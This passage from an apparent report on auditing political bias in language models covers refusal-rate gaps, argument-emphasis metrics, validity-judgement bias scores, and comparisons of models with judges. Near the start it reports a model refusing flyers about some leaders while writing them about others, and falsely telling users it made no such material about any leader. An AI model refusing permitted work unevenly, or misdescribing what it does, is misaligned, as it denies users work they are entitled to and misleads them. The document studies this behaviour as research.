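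Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote all five requested flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles III, but none against Xi Jinping, Mohammed bin Salman or the king of Thailand. It sometimes replied that it did not make such material about any political leader, even though it wrote the flyers against Trump. Llama 4 Maverick refused no requests about the first group of places and 30% of requests about the second. Grok 4 Fast refused no requests about either group.

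Accuracy can't justify this gap, because there are many true criticisms to make of the countries with stricter laws. The laws don't fully explain it either, since Taiwan protects political speech but had the fifth-highest refusal rate. The board sent all its requests in English through APIs, not the companies' own chatbots.

The board also asked for yes-or-no opinions. The models were more likely to say that users should support the governments with freer speech, but also more likely to advise against joining protests in the restrictive countries. In their explanations, they mostly mentioned the danger to protesters and the risk of breaking the law, and seldom praised the government. An auditor who recorded only the answers, and not this framing, might mistake the advice for sympathy with those governments.

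### Bias or an accurate description

When a model writes harsher headlines about one politician than another, the politicians may have behaved differently. If a court has convicted one senator of fraud and nobody has accused the other of anything, the headlines about them should not be equally favourable. A difference in tone is evidence of bias only if it remains after the auditor has accounted for differences in conduct.

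Name swaps hold the conduct fixed, but the name can still carry relevant information. The Japanese power company TEPCO had one of the lowest scores in the January audit, and Elbouanani and colleagues suggest the Fukushima nuclear disaster as a reason. A model asked how risky TEPCO is should take the disaster into account. If the task is to decide whether a sentence about a clean inspection reports a violation, the disaster is irrelevant and a lower score is an error.

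Invented conflicts are harder to judge because a scenario can be more plausible in one direction than in the other. Qwen3.5-122B rejected the premise for only one of the two countries in 22.3% of the main *Poli-Bias* pairs, for example by calling the events factually wrong. When Abboud and colleagues told the models to accept the premise, the differences shrank for both Qwen models and for MiniMax M2.7. Some of the uneven treatment therefore seems to come from the models treating some attacks as less believable than others. This is still a failure to do the task, since the scenarios were hypothetical and set in the future, but it is different from excusing one country's crimes.

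An auditor can check free writing about real events by defining a loaded word in advance and testing whether the model applies it consistently. Suppose "invasion" is defined as sending ground troops into another state without its consent. If a model uses the word for nine of ten such cases and calls the tenth a "security operation", the inconsistency needs an explanation. If it uses "invasion" for all ten, and one country carried out eight of them, the model will use the word far more often about that country while still describing events accurately.

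## Measuring how a model argues

Two essays on the death penalty can both use a moral frame but make different arguments, one about executing innocent people and the other about justice for victims' families. To find out which arguments a model stresses, an auditor needs a list of arguments it could have used. Another kind of test gives the model arguments to assess and checks whether it judges them by their logic or by which side their conclusions favour.

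### A list of 243 arguments

Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan took their list from ArgKP, a public dataset for argumentation research. Crowd workers wrote short arguments about 28 proposals, such as abolishing capital punishment. A professional debater then summarised the main considerations as key points, one-line claims such as "School uniform reduces bullying". The dataset has 127 key points for the proposals and 116 against. A typical proposal has nine key points, though abolishing nuclear weapons has only three.

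In July and August 2026 they turned each proposal into a neutral question ("Should we abolish capital punishment?") and sent it to eight models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o, Grok 4, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.7-Plus, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2. They asked for answers of up to 50, 100, 150, 200 and 1,000 words, and also asked without a limit. They requested five answers per set-up and had 6,645 responses after excluding refusals.

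Claude Haiku 4.5 then checked each response against every key point on its topic and gave one of three verdicts:

- asserted, if the response makes the point as a claim of its own, even briefly
- dismissed, if it raises the point only to rebut it
- absent, if it doesn't mention the point

### Scoring one short answer

Compulsory voting has seven key points. The three in favour are that it makes results more representative, that it gets people interested in politics, and that voting is a duty. The four against are that citizens have a right not to vote, that abstaining also expresses a preference, that forced voters choose at random, and that some people can't get to the polls. On the social axis, the case for compulsory voting counts as authoritarian and the case against as libertarian. Suppose a model gives this invented answer:

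> Countries differ on this. Compulsory voting violates citizens' right to abstain and encourages careless votes. Some argue that it increases representation, but reluctant voters represent nobody. Voting should remain voluntary.

Coverage is the share of key points that the answer asserts. This answer asserts two (the right not to vote and random choices), dismisses one (representation) and leaves out four, so its coverage is 2/7, or 29%. The researchers calculate a model's coverage by averaging over repeated answers, key points and topics.

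Elaboration is the share of the answer that each argument takes up. The number of words for argument *a* is

*S*(*a*) = *d*(*a*) + Σ len(*s*) / *n*(*s*),

where *d*(*a*) is the number of words that express only that argument. The sum covers every span *s* that the argument shares with others, and divides the span's length equally among the *n*(*s*) arguments that use it. The right not to vote has five words of its own ("violates citizens' right to abstain") and half of "Compulsory voting", so it gets 5 + 2/2 = 6 words. Careless votes get 3 + 2/2 = 4, and representation gets 2. In a 30-word answer, that makes 20%, 13% and 7%. Hedges such as "some argue" count for nobody, and neither does the remark about reluctant voters, because it isn't on the list.

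Order is simply which side's argument comes first, and here it is the libertarian side's.

Assertion asymmetry is how much the balance of space changes when dismissed arguments no longer count. If the libertarian side has 10 words and the authoritarian side has 2, the balance is (10 − 2)/(10 + 2) = +0.67. Excluding the dismissed authoritarian argument leaves 10 words to 0, a balance of +1, so the asymmetry is +0.33.

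Measuring which arguments a model prioritizes requires answers of several lengths, because the arguments it still includes under a tight word limit are presumably the ones it treats as essential. The table shows how many of five invented answers assert each point at each word limit.

| Key point | 50 words | 100 words | 150 words | 200 words | Tier | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right not to vote | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | Core | 3 |
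| Random choices | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Contextual | 2 |
| Representation | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | Marginal | 1 |
| Duty to vote | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Absent | 0 |

A core argument appears in at least three of the five answers at every limit, and a contextual argument does so at some limits but not all. A marginal argument appears at least once, but never in three or more of the five answers at any limit. If the other three key points are also absent, the libertarian side has 5 priority points and the authoritarian side has 1.

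For any of these totals, the political tilt on a topic is (*L* − *R*)/(*L* + *R*), where *L* is the libertarian or left total and *R* is the authoritarian or right total. The tilt on an axis is the average over its topics. In the example, the priority tilt is (5 − 1)/6 = +0.67. Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan describe the calculation a little differently, but this formula reproduces the baselines they report.

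The baselines are needed because the list isn't perfectly balanced. Compulsory voting has four libertarian points and three authoritarian ones, so a model that treated all seven alike would have a tilt of (4 − 3)/7 = +0.14 on that topic. Across all the topics, the same calculation gives +0.040 on the social axis and +0.063 on the economic axis.

### What the eight models stressed

All eight models leaned libertarian and left on both priority and elaboration. The last two columns show how often a response opened with an argument from the libertarian or left side.

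| Model | Priority, social | Priority, economic | Elaboration, social | Elaboration, economic | Opens libertarian | Opens left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +0.242 | +0.118 | +0.153 | +0.254 | 60% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.362 | +0.179 | +0.215 | +0.377 | 62% | 60% |
| GPT-4o | +0.345 | +0.220 | +0.316 | +0.436 | 68% | 61% |
| Grok 4 | +0.301 | +0.089 | +0.225 | +0.161 | 58% | 52% |
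| Gemma 4 31B | +0.270 | +0.222 | +0.181 | +0.343 | 55% | 56% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | +0.291 | +0.237 | +0.294 | +0.341 | 67% | 55% |
| Kimi K3 | +0.312 | +0.209 | +0.201 | +0.317 | 65% | 56% |
| GLM-5.2 | +0.314 | +0.162 | +0.238 | +0.265 | 66% | 59% |
| Baseline | +0.040 | +0.063 | +0.040 | +0.063 | | |

A tilt of +0.30 means one side gets about 65% of the total and the other 35%. The average economic tilt was +0.18 for priority and +0.31 for elaboration, so the models gave left-wing arguments a larger share of the space than of the priority points. On the social axis, the tilt was larger for priority (+0.30) than for elaboration (+0.23). An auditor who used only one of the measures could misjudge whether the economic or the social lean is stronger.

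The one exception was on coverage, where Grok 4 fell 0.048 below the economic baseline while the other seven models were 0.075 to 0.181 above it. Grok's economic tilts on the other two measures were also within one standard deviation of the baseline, so there is little evidence that it stressed left-wing economic arguments.

The models also dismissed authoritarian arguments more often than libertarian ones. Of the responses that opened with an authoritarian argument, 9.6% did so only to rebut it, compared with 2.0% of those that opened with a libertarian argument. Leaving out dismissed arguments moved the balance of space further towards the libertarian side in every model, by 0.07 on average. On the economic axis, the average shift was 0.03 to the left, but Claude and Grok moved slightly to the right.

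Some differences between models reflect response length rather than politics. With a limit of 1,000 words, Claude wrote 881 on average and Grok 280, so Claude covered more arguments. Coverage was about the same among responses of similar length. The share of core arguments, which ranged from 13.4% to 22.2%, is also a poor measure of how selective a model is, because it was lowest for models whose answers varied most between runs.

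### How a tilt can arise without a lean

The economic results come from only nine topics: intellectual property, austerity, libertarianism, private military companies, affirmative action, urbanisation, and subsidies for journalism, space exploration and vocational education. Taxes, wages and health care are missing. If one topic switched from +0.5 to −0.5, the average would fall by 0.11, which is almost the whole gap between the average priority tilt and its baseline. The published standard deviations don't reflect this uncertainty because they come from repeating the same questions.

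The proposals are also unevenly split, with the left supporting six of the nine on economic topics and the right supporting three, so a model that tends to stress the case for a proposal will seem to lean left. Suppose a model has no political lean but puts the supporters' argument first 72% of the time. It would open with a left-wing argument in (6 × 0.72 + 3 × 0.28)/9 = 57% of its economic answers, which matches the average for the eight models.

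That habit can't fully explain the average elaboration tilt, because supporters of the proposals would need about 97% of the space to produce it, which seems far too much for answers to neutral questions. The social axis is also nearly balanced, with libertarians supporting ten proposals and authoritarians nine, so the libertarian tilt is the more secure finding.

But a libertarian tilt isn't necessarily a tilt towards the American left. The rights to bear arms and to homeschool both count as libertarian on this axis, and both are causes of the American right. Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan report averages over all 19 social topics, which could hide opposite tilts on guns and cannabis. Reporting the tilt on each topic would be more useful for comparing a model with the two parties.

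Some arguments also deserve more space than others. The list includes both "The death penalty prevents crimes" and the claim that it is ineffective at deterring them. A model that asserts the claim with better evidence and rebuts the other will favour one side because it is accurate. Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan accept this, and say they measure emphasis without judging whether the arguments are sound. As with paired requests, an auditor could expect balance only on the moral points, such as whether the state may ever kill.

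A list made by crowd workers may also omit arguments that an economist or a constitutional lawyer would use. Any such argument in a response is not counted in the totals. People from each side could review the list before the test and add what is missing.

Finally, the verdicts don't capture weak commitment unless the response rebuts the argument. One of the invented minimum-wage answers at the start said, "Some business groups claim that it could lead to job losses." Under the judge's instructions, that would probably count as asserted, like the plain statements for the other side. Elaboration would still show the difference in how much space each side got, but an auditor who cares about tone has to measure hedging separately.

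### Whether a model argues equally well for both sides

Arguments can also be compared by their accuracy. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had chatbots try to persuade people to support a candidate in the United States, Canada or Poland, then fact-checked the chatbots' claims. In all three countries, models arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims. Scientific American quotes David Rand, one of the researchers, as saying that the pro-Trump model made "way more inaccurate claims".

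*AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary in *Nature*, reports that most of the thousands of chatbot statements researchers checked were accurate, and that supplying factual information was among the strongest predictors of successful persuasion. A model could therefore write equally long and forceful cases for two candidates while giving one candidate's supporters worse information. It is not clear whether the models had fewer true points to use in favour of the right-wing candidates or repeated false ones that were common in their training text.

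A model may also argue more persuasively for one side than the other. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) describes an experiment in which people talked about feminism with a voice-based model. The model moved people towards whichever side the researchers assigned it, but the effect was stronger for the progressive position. It also used different rhetorical techniques for each side. Even without instructions to persuade, it moved people towards the view that feminism has not gone far enough. The researchers suggest that a model argues less coherently when its instructions conflict with its training. That is plausible, but the participants may also have been more willing to move towards the progressive position.

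A model's more persuasive arguments can be rated lower in quality. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, had o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash debate 145 questions, most of them moral dilemmas unrelated to party politics. The models were more persuasive when they defended the answer they had given before the debate. GPT-5 compared each model's arguments for the two sides without being told which side the model preferred, and rated the arguments against the model's own answer as clearer and more relevant.

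The judge of the debates, Claude 3.5 Haiku, may explain this contradiction. On any given question, it picked the same answer in 78% to 86% of its decisions, almost regardless of who was arguing. If Haiku usually shared the debaters' original opinions, they would win more often when defending those opinions, even with weaker arguments. An auditor who wants to compare the quality of left-wing and right-wing essays should therefore rate the essays directly instead of counting which ones persuade a model.

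Using a model to rate the arguments in the essays can also be unreliable. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026) gave models arguments that an earlier study had classed as strong or weak, and found that they couldn't accurately identify the stronger ones. Checking the facts in each essay is probably a better start, because a false claim is easier to identify than a weak argument.

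### Judging an argument by its conclusion

If a model can't assess arguments reliably, its mistakes may favour one side. Gubelmann and Karray (2025) tested this in *Assessing Reliability and Political Bias In LLMs' Judgements*. They asked models whether arguments were valid, meaning that the premises, if true, would support the conclusion. An absurd argument with false premises can still be valid. The table gives one of their pairs, slightly reworded.

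| | Favours the right | Favours the left |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | Haley is a better politician than Harris, because Haley is a Republican, Harris is a Democrat, and every Republican is a better politician than every Democrat. | Harris is a better politician than Haley, because Harris is a Democrat, Haley is a Republican, and every Democrat is a better politician than every Republican. |
| Invalid | The same, except that every Republican is a *taller* politician than every Democrat. | The same, except that every Democrat is a *taller* politician than every Republican. |

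The two valid arguments have the same logical form, so a model that accepts one should accept the other. They are formal inferences, in which the form alone guarantees the conclusion. Half of the test used material inferences, in which the premises only make the conclusion reasonable. In one, the speaker prefers Haley because the Republican Party seems more competent on immigration and foreign policy, the issues the speaker cares about most. In the left-favouring counterpart, the speaker prefers Harris because of abortion access and health care.

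Gubelmann and Karray varied the order of the premises, moved the conclusion, and sometimes inserted an irrelevant sentence about the sun rising every day. They also varied the instructions and showed the models 0, 8 or 32 solved examples first. This produced 3,216 English prompts and the same number in German about Swiss politics. They ran nearly every prompt three times on 16 configurations of older models, including GPT-4o and several versions of Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Mistral.

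Their bias score counts only wrong answers. A false positive is an invalid argument that the model calls valid, and a false negative is a valid argument that it calls invalid. With *N* arguments on each side,

Bias = [(FP_right − FN_right) − (FP_left − FN_left)] / *N*.

A negative score means the model favours the left. In one example, a model makes 100 false positives and 30 false negatives on 1,000 right-favouring arguments, a difference of 70. On 1,000 left-favouring arguments, it makes 150 false positives and 45 false negatives, a difference of 105. The score is (70 − 105)/1,000, or −3.5%.

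More simply, the score is the difference between the shares of right-favouring and left-favouring arguments that the model accepts as valid. This is because false positives minus false negatives equals the number of arguments the model calls valid minus the number that are valid, and the number that are valid is the same for both sides, so it cancels out. If half of each set is valid, the model in the example accepts 57.0% of the arguments for the right and 60.5% of those for the left.

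Comparing accuracy on the two sides could miss this bias. Suppose a model wrongly rejects 100 valid arguments for the right and wrongly accepts 100 invalid ones for the left, again out of 1,000 arguments per side. It is 90% accurate on both sides, but its bias score is −20%. Conversely, a model that made 100 errors of each kind on the right and none on the left would score zero, even though it judged right-favouring arguments much less accurately. An auditor should therefore report both the accuracy gap and the bias score.

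### Small political errors among larger ones

In English, the average bias score was −6% without solved examples, −3% with 8 and −4% with 32. Eleven of the 16 configurations had a statistically significant left lean, and none had a significant right lean. Mistral 7B scored between −8% and −12%, while GPT-4o stayed between −2% and +1%. In German, the average went from −3% to +1% as the number of examples rose, so the models showed no stable lean on Swiss politics.

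The significance tests probably overstate the evidence because they treat more than 9,000 answers per model as independent, even though the answers come from a few basic arguments repeated with different wording and instructions. The English arguments also used only two pairs of politicians, Haley with Harris and Trump with Biden. In the name-swap audit described earlier, Trump's name alone drew much less favourable labels than Biden's, so some of the lean measured here may be a response to particular politicians more than to their parties.

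The English scores averaged −3% for material inferences and −5% for formal ones. Gubelmann and Karray had expected material inferences to show more bias because they leave more room for judgement. The formal arguments may have shown more bias because they contain a cruder premise. A model that confuses validity with plausibility might treat the claim that every Democrat is better than every Republican as slightly less implausible than the reverse claim.

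Irrelevant details affected the models far more than politics did. Without solved examples, the sentence about the sun led them to reject about 80% of valid arguments. The researchers also replaced the politicians with chess and poker players, and the models favoured chess players by 7 points. That preference almost disappeared with 32 examples, while the political one remained. This suggests that the political lean is harder to remove, but the researchers ran the chess and poker version only once.

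The test has limited use for stronger models. With 32 examples, GPT-4o already judged 97% of invalid and 99% of valid English arguments correctly, which leaves almost no errors that could reveal a bias. Auditors of newer models will need harder arguments, such as ones with a subtle gap between the evidence and the conclusion.

### The same conclusion from different users

Another test keeps the conclusion fixed and changes the arguments for it. In *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026), models debated users with different political orientations. A left-wing user might defend a conservative position, and a right-wing user a progressive one, each with arguments typical of their own political orientation.

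The models were more willing to adopt progressive positions. But they also adopted the same position 13.6 percentage points more often with users on the left than with users on the right (95% confidence interval 11.6 to 15.7). The gap between left-wing and radical right-wing users was 27.5 points, and the pattern held across most topics. A lean towards progressive conclusions therefore can't fully explain these differences.

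Left-wing users may have persuaded the models more often because the models are more easily persuaded by left-wing reasons, or because those users made better arguments. A model should be easier to persuade with a good argument, so the gap between users isn't enough to establish bias. To test for bias, people could rate the arguments without knowing who made them, and the researchers could then compare only arguments of similar quality.

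### Arguing under pressure

In most of the tests so far, the model gives a single answer. *PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) instead puts eight models through 20 four-stage role-plays. In one, a city installs AI cameras to stop muggings, and the model has to say how it feels about them. A privacy group then asks it to sue the city. Next, crime falls, but the model's character gets a warning for a minor infraction, and the model has to say what is non-negotiable. Finally, the system wrongly flags the character as a suspect, and the model has to say what it is sacrificing and why. After the role-play, the model reflects on its choices.

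Three judge models rate each answer from 0 to 20 on ten traits. Five count as conservative: tradition, deference to authority, risk aversion, individual responsibility and moral certainty. The other five count as liberal: progress, egalitarianism, openness to difference, collective responsibility and nuanced pragmatism. The overall score is a weighted sum of the ratings after 10 is subtracted from each. The weights are about +1 for liberal traits and about −1 for conservative ones, so scores run from −100 (right) to +100 (left).

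The models committed more strongly to their positions during the role-plays but did not change sides. On a scale from 0 to 5, their commitment averaged 3.08 when they answered a direct political question and 4.47 during the role-plays, peaking at 4.75 when they faced a deadline. Their political score moved by only 0.61 points on average between the first stage and the last. A single question may therefore be enough to find which way a model leans, though it will understate how strongly the model can argue for that position. Some of the extra commitment must come from the prompts, because a model that has to name its non-negotiables can hardly remain neutral.

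The overall scores are less reliable. Adding up the published trait ratings gives +14 to +28 for seven of the models and −17.84 for Grok 4.1. But elsewhere Khetan and Khetan give Grok scores of −22.7 and −7.81, and say the second isn't significantly different from zero.

The scale also scores moderation as left-wing. When the researchers gave the judges a deliberately balanced answer, it scored +15.5, slightly more than Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's +14.18. This is partly due to the choice of traits. An answer rated 10 on eight of them, 18 on nuanced pragmatism and 6 on moral certainty would score 0.875 × 8 + 1 × 4 = +11 with no liberal content. Those two traits account for about a third of the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Grok, so part of that gap is a difference in how confidently the models write.

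The models' positions on individual issues were more mixed than their totals suggest. GPT-5.4-mini favoured a $25 minimum wage, while Claude and Grok opposed it. All eight models would let speakers with extreme views give a talk, and all opposed or leaned against teaching gender theory in elementary schools.

The role-play makes even these positions hard to interpret, since a model told to speak as a worried parent may imitate how such a parent would argue. Khetan and Khetan suggest pairing each scenario with its opposite, for example a right to refuse service on religious grounds and a duty to serve everyone regardless of religion. If a model sided with its assigned character in both versions, its answers would show how well it plays a role but reveal very little about its politics.

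## Measuring political lean in legal reasoning

The answer to a legal question is supposed to follow from a text, earlier rulings and a set of facts. This gives an auditor a firmer standard than a survey question does, as in the earlier example of the two campaign offices that underpaid their interns.

Human judges complicate this measurement because their politics affects their rulings too. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026) recounts research establishing that US Supreme Court justices' votes partly reflect their ideology, which researchers often infer from the party of the president who nominated them. Lawyers disagree about what to make of this. *Artificial Intelligence and Constitutional Interpretation* (Coan and Surden, 2025) describes a spectrum from formalists, who emphasise how far the law settles cases, to realists, who emphasise how often it leaves room for moral or political judgement.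 When the Supreme Court splits five to four, a model that sides with the minority may have a political lean, or it may have read the law as four experienced judges did.

### Placing models among the justices

Aldahoul and colleagues, who compared models with legislators and voters, also compared them with Supreme Court justices. They asked 40 models to pretend to be a Supreme Court judge and to answer "Side A", "Side B" or "Neither" in 1,749 cases from 2006 to 2026. They then estimated ideal points for the models and 16 justices on one scale, with Antonin Scalia fixed on the conservative side and Ruth Bader Ginsburg on the liberal side.

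Every model in the chart was to the left of John Roberts and Anthony Kennedy, two moderate conservatives. The models nearest the centre included GPT-5.4 Mini and GLM 5 Turbo. Four small models, including Llama 3.2 1B, were further left than Ketanji Brown Jackson, at the liberal end. The chart omits eight of the 40 models because they answered "Neither" in more than half of the cases.

The lean looks smaller in a simpler count. Most models agreed about equally often with justices appointed by Democrats and by Republicans, largely because the Court decides many cases unanimously or nearly so. Suppose 50 of 100 cases are unanimous and the other 50 split along party lines. A model that matches the Court in every unanimous case and sides with the Democratic appointees in 30 of the divided ones agrees with them in 80% of all cases and with the Republican appointees in 70%. Its 20-point lean in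 the divided cases becomes a 10-point gap overall. An auditor should therefore report divided cases separately.

Being left of Roberts is also weak evidence that a model is left of centre. The scale puts Neil Gorsuch closer to the centre than Roberts or Kennedy, although most observers consider him the most conservative of the three. The models may have contributed to this. About nine justices vote in a typical case, but up to 40 models do, so the models' answers help determine what the scale measures and where the justices fall on it.

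### Rulings a model may remember

Supreme Court decisions are famous, so a model's web training data probably covers most of them. The model's "vote" on a case may therefore reproduce a memorized outcome.

*How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (Zheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence of this. Its benchmark, LePhilBench, includes 110 test cases in which the Court issued one majority opinion and one dissent. Ten models read the facts and a yes-or-no legal question, with no information about any judge. On average, they gave the Court's answer 90.88% of the time, with individual models ranging from 76.67% (Qwen3.7-Flash) to 96.67% (Claude Opus 5). Always giving the more common answer would have matched the Court in 57.27% of cases.

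Zheng and colleagues attribute this mostly to recall. They acknowledge that recall is hard to separate from reasoning, since a model could also reach the majority's answer by reasoning as the majority did. But the justices disagreed in these cases, so a 91% match from reasoning alone would be surprising. The models also seemed to rely on memory when the task changed. The researchers gave them a profile of a judge's legal philosophy, without the name, and asked how that judge would decide. The models were right 83% of the time about judges who had written for the Court, but only 41% of the time about dissenters.

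This seems at first to conflict with the models' position to the left of Roberts. Conservatives won most of the close cases in this period, so a model that repeated the outcomes should have looked fairly conservative.

A small number of departures from the Court could account for the difference. Suppose the conservative side won 60 of 100 divided cases. A model that recalled and repeated every outcome would cast 60 conservative votes. If it instead voted liberal in nine of the conservative wins and repeated the other 91 outcomes, it would cast 51. That would place it to the left of a justice who was always in the majority, even though nearly all of its votes came from memory.

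Poor recall of case outcomes could also look like a liberal lean. Conservatives won most of the close cases, so a model's place on the scale partly reflects how often it sides with the winners. A small model that recalls few outcomes and often guesses would miss many of them, and the scale might place it among the dissenters, toward the liberal end. That fits the four small models at that end, including Llama 3.2 1B, whose votes on bills in Congress were also unreliable. This explanation is untested, and the two studies also used different models, cases and prompts. Still, an auditor can't treat a model's position on the justices' scale as evidence of ideology until someone has separated the effects of ideology and recall.

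The cleanest way to do that is to use cases decided after the model's training ended. If there are too few, the auditor can first ask the model to name each case and its outcome, then score the cases it recognises separately. Lower-court cases may help too. *Large Legal Fictions* (2024) tested whether models would accept false premises about cases, such as a dissent that a judge never wrote, and found that they made up more about lower-court cases, so they presumably remember those rulings less well. But a model that doesn't remember a case may make up a precedent for it, so the auditor should include the relevant law in the prompt.

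### Comparing answers with the public and the training text

In *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?*, Xu, Santosh and colleagues (2025) compared models with the public instead of the justices. They used a survey in which at least 1,500 Americans gave their views on each of 32 Supreme Court cases. They put the same questions to eight models, now old, including GPT-4o, two versions of Llama 3 and two of the open model OLMo. Each model answered 30 times per case, five times for each of six prompts, and its score was the share of answers that supported the Court's decision.

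They also estimated how strongly the models' training data supported the decision in each case. They searched five public training collections by keyword, had Llama 3 70B rate each document's support for the decision, and averaged the ratings. Across the 32 cases, OLMo's answers correlated with the ratings for Dolma, its own training collection, at 0.57 for one version and 0.63 for the other. Most models' answers did not correlate significantly with public opinion.

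Xu and colleagues conclude that models reflect their training data more than they reflect people. This is plausible for OLMo, because its developers published its exact training data. The evidence is weaker for models in general. GPT-4o also correlated with these collections, although OpenAI has not disclosed its training data, which suggests that large collections of web text resemble one another. Llama 3 70B both rated the documents and was one of the models tested, so its own political lean could have biased the estimates for the training text. With only 32 cases, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.63 runs from about 0.36 to 0.80.

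A correlation also can't measure a lean, so an auditor needs the average difference between the model's support and the public's as well. If a model supported every decision 20 percentage points less often than the public did, the correlation would still be 1. This may explain why Xu and colleagues found a close link to the first stage of training, while comparisons of base and instruction-tuned models found that tuning moved them left. Tuning could shift a model's answers on every case by a similar amount and leave the correlation with its training text almost unchanged.

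### Whose reasons a model's reasons resemble

Two judges can cast the same vote for different reasons, so some researchers compare the reasons. Bignotti and Camassa (2024), in *Legal Minds, Algorithmic Decisions*, used 17 rulings of the Italian Constitutional Court from 1975 to 2023 on subjects such as fertility treatment, same-sex parents and assisted suicide. In each case, an applicant challenged a law, the State usually defended it, and the Court ruled on it.

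1. GPT-4 Turbo read each ruling and summarised every party's arguments under the relevant articles of the constitution.
2. In a separate request, it read only the background of the case and argued for its own position, five times per case.
3. An embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers called a vector, converted all the arguments. The researchers had trained it on pairs of arguments that they had labelled as agreeing or opposed, so that opposed arguments would end up far apart.
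4. They measured the cosine distance between GPT-4's vector **A** and each party's vector **B**:

*d* = 1 − (**A** · **B**) / (‖**A**‖ ‖**B**‖).

The distance is 0 when two vectors point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. On average, GPT-4's arguments were closest to the applicant's (0.20 to 0.29), followed by the Court's (0.39 to 0.44) and the State's (0.65 to 0.69). The averages varied with the run and the prompt, but the order was the same in every run. The distances by verdict, for the longer version of the prompt, are more informative.

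| Court's verdict on the challenge | To applicant | To Court | To State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfounded | 0.24 | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| Inadmissible | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.66 |
| Partly founded | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.65 |
| Founded | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.69 |

GPT-4's answers stayed close to the applicant's position even when the applicant lost. This counts against recall as the explanation, because a model drawing on memorized rulings should have moved towards the Court's reasons in those cases. GPT-4 may have held less information about Italian constitutional law than later models hold about the US Supreme Court.

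Bignotti and Camassa describe the result as a progressive lean, because the applicant usually wanted a more progressive reading of the constitution. That description fits most of the 17 cases, in which applicants sought recognition for same-sex parents or wider access to fertility treatment. But the applicant was also the party that attacked a law, asserted a right, and raised the question the Court had to answer. Even the shorter prompt contained that question as the applicant had framed it. A model asked whether a law violates equality may write about equality simply because the question mentions it, which would bring its answer close to the applicant's argument regardless of politics.

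Even within the list, the applicant isn't always on the progressive side. In ruling 334 of 2008, the applicants were Italy's two houses of parliament, which took the conservative side by objecting to court decisions that allowed doctors to stop life support for Eluana Englaro, a woman in a vegetative state. One such case among 17 isn't enough to distinguish a preference for applicants from a preference for progressive positions, particularly when the published averages don't separate it from the others. A better test would include many challenges from the right.

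| Invented challenge | A model that favours progressive readings | A model that favours challengers |
|---|---|---|
| A same-sex couple challenges a limit on fertility treatment | Closer to the applicant | Closer to the applicant |
| A religious school challenges a ban on discrimination | Closer to the State | Closer to the applicant |

The sizes of the distances are also hard to interpret because the researchers trained the embedding model to push opposed arguments apart. The distance of 0.66, for example, doesn't mean that GPT-4 disagreed with the State three times as much as with the applicant. The researchers also told GPT-4 to take one definite position, which may be why it tended to ignore competing values, such as the protection of embryos in a case about research.

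### Whether the argument is valid

Validity tests don't require deciding which side should win. Gubelmann and Karray used pairs of partisan arguments with the same logical form. *Too Fast, Too Shallow* (Gubelmann and Hongler, 2026) later applied this approach to constitutional law, using three datasets on three constitutional questions, each from a different constitutional system, and covering two languages. The study ran about 196,000 evaluations on 19 models.

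The models labelled less than 70% of the arguments correctly, and logically irrelevant features heavily influenced their labels. Models trained to reason step by step did not do reliably better. Some medium-sized open models without that training beat both GPT-4o and the open reasoning models.

Gubelmann and Hongler found that the models were not uniformly subject to political bias. Some of them may still be biased, because the finding would also hold if half the models leaned left and half leaned right, or if one model leaned left on one constitutional question and right on another. The models also made enough errors for a large lean to be possible. With 30% errors on each side, and equal numbers of valid and invalid arguments, the bias score from the earlier partisan tests could in principle be anywhere from −60% to +60%. A company choosing one model needs that model's score, which a finding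 about 19 models together doesn't provide.

Unstable answers are a problem for all legal tests. Purushothama, Min and colleagues found in *Not ready for the bench* that subtle changes to a prompt altered how models interpreted legal texts. Other researchers found that some older models gave inconsistent answers to up to half of a set of legal disputes, even when the question was identical and the temperature was zero. Researchers should therefore run each legal case repeatedly and in several wordings, as they should with questionnaires.

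### Changing one feature of a case

Experiments can isolate an influence on a decision by varying only that influence in the case file. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran gave GPT-4o an appeal that Spamann and Klöhn had given to 31 US federal judges and to a group of law students. The defendant was a military officer convicted of aiding war crimes. The precedent supported either the conviction or its reversal, and the defendant was either a remorseful Croat or an unrepentant Serb. GPT-4o decided each of the four combinations 25 times.

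When precedent supported convicting the remorseful defendant, GPT-4o upheld the conviction every time, the students 91% of the time and the judges 40% of the time. Across all four versions of the case, the defendant's character significantly affected the judges' decisions but not GPT-4o's. Posner and Saran called the model "a formalist judge, not a human judge" in the first version of their paper, from January 2025.

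Sympathy affected the judges' decisions, but none of them mentioned it in their written explanations. Measuring bias from stated reasons alone can therefore miss something that influenced a judge or a model.

Newer models were less consistent. In the published version, Llama 4 Scout was harsher on the unsympathetic defendant, Gemini 3 Pro showed no such effect, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was harsher on the sympathetic one at one of two temperatures. GPT-4.1 followed precedent at a temperature of 1.0 but did the opposite at 0.7. The trial judgment came almost word for word from a real case, so a model might have recognised it. But the real appeal court acquitted the defendant, while GPT-4o mostly upheld the conviction, so recall of the outcome can't explain GPT-4o's decisions.

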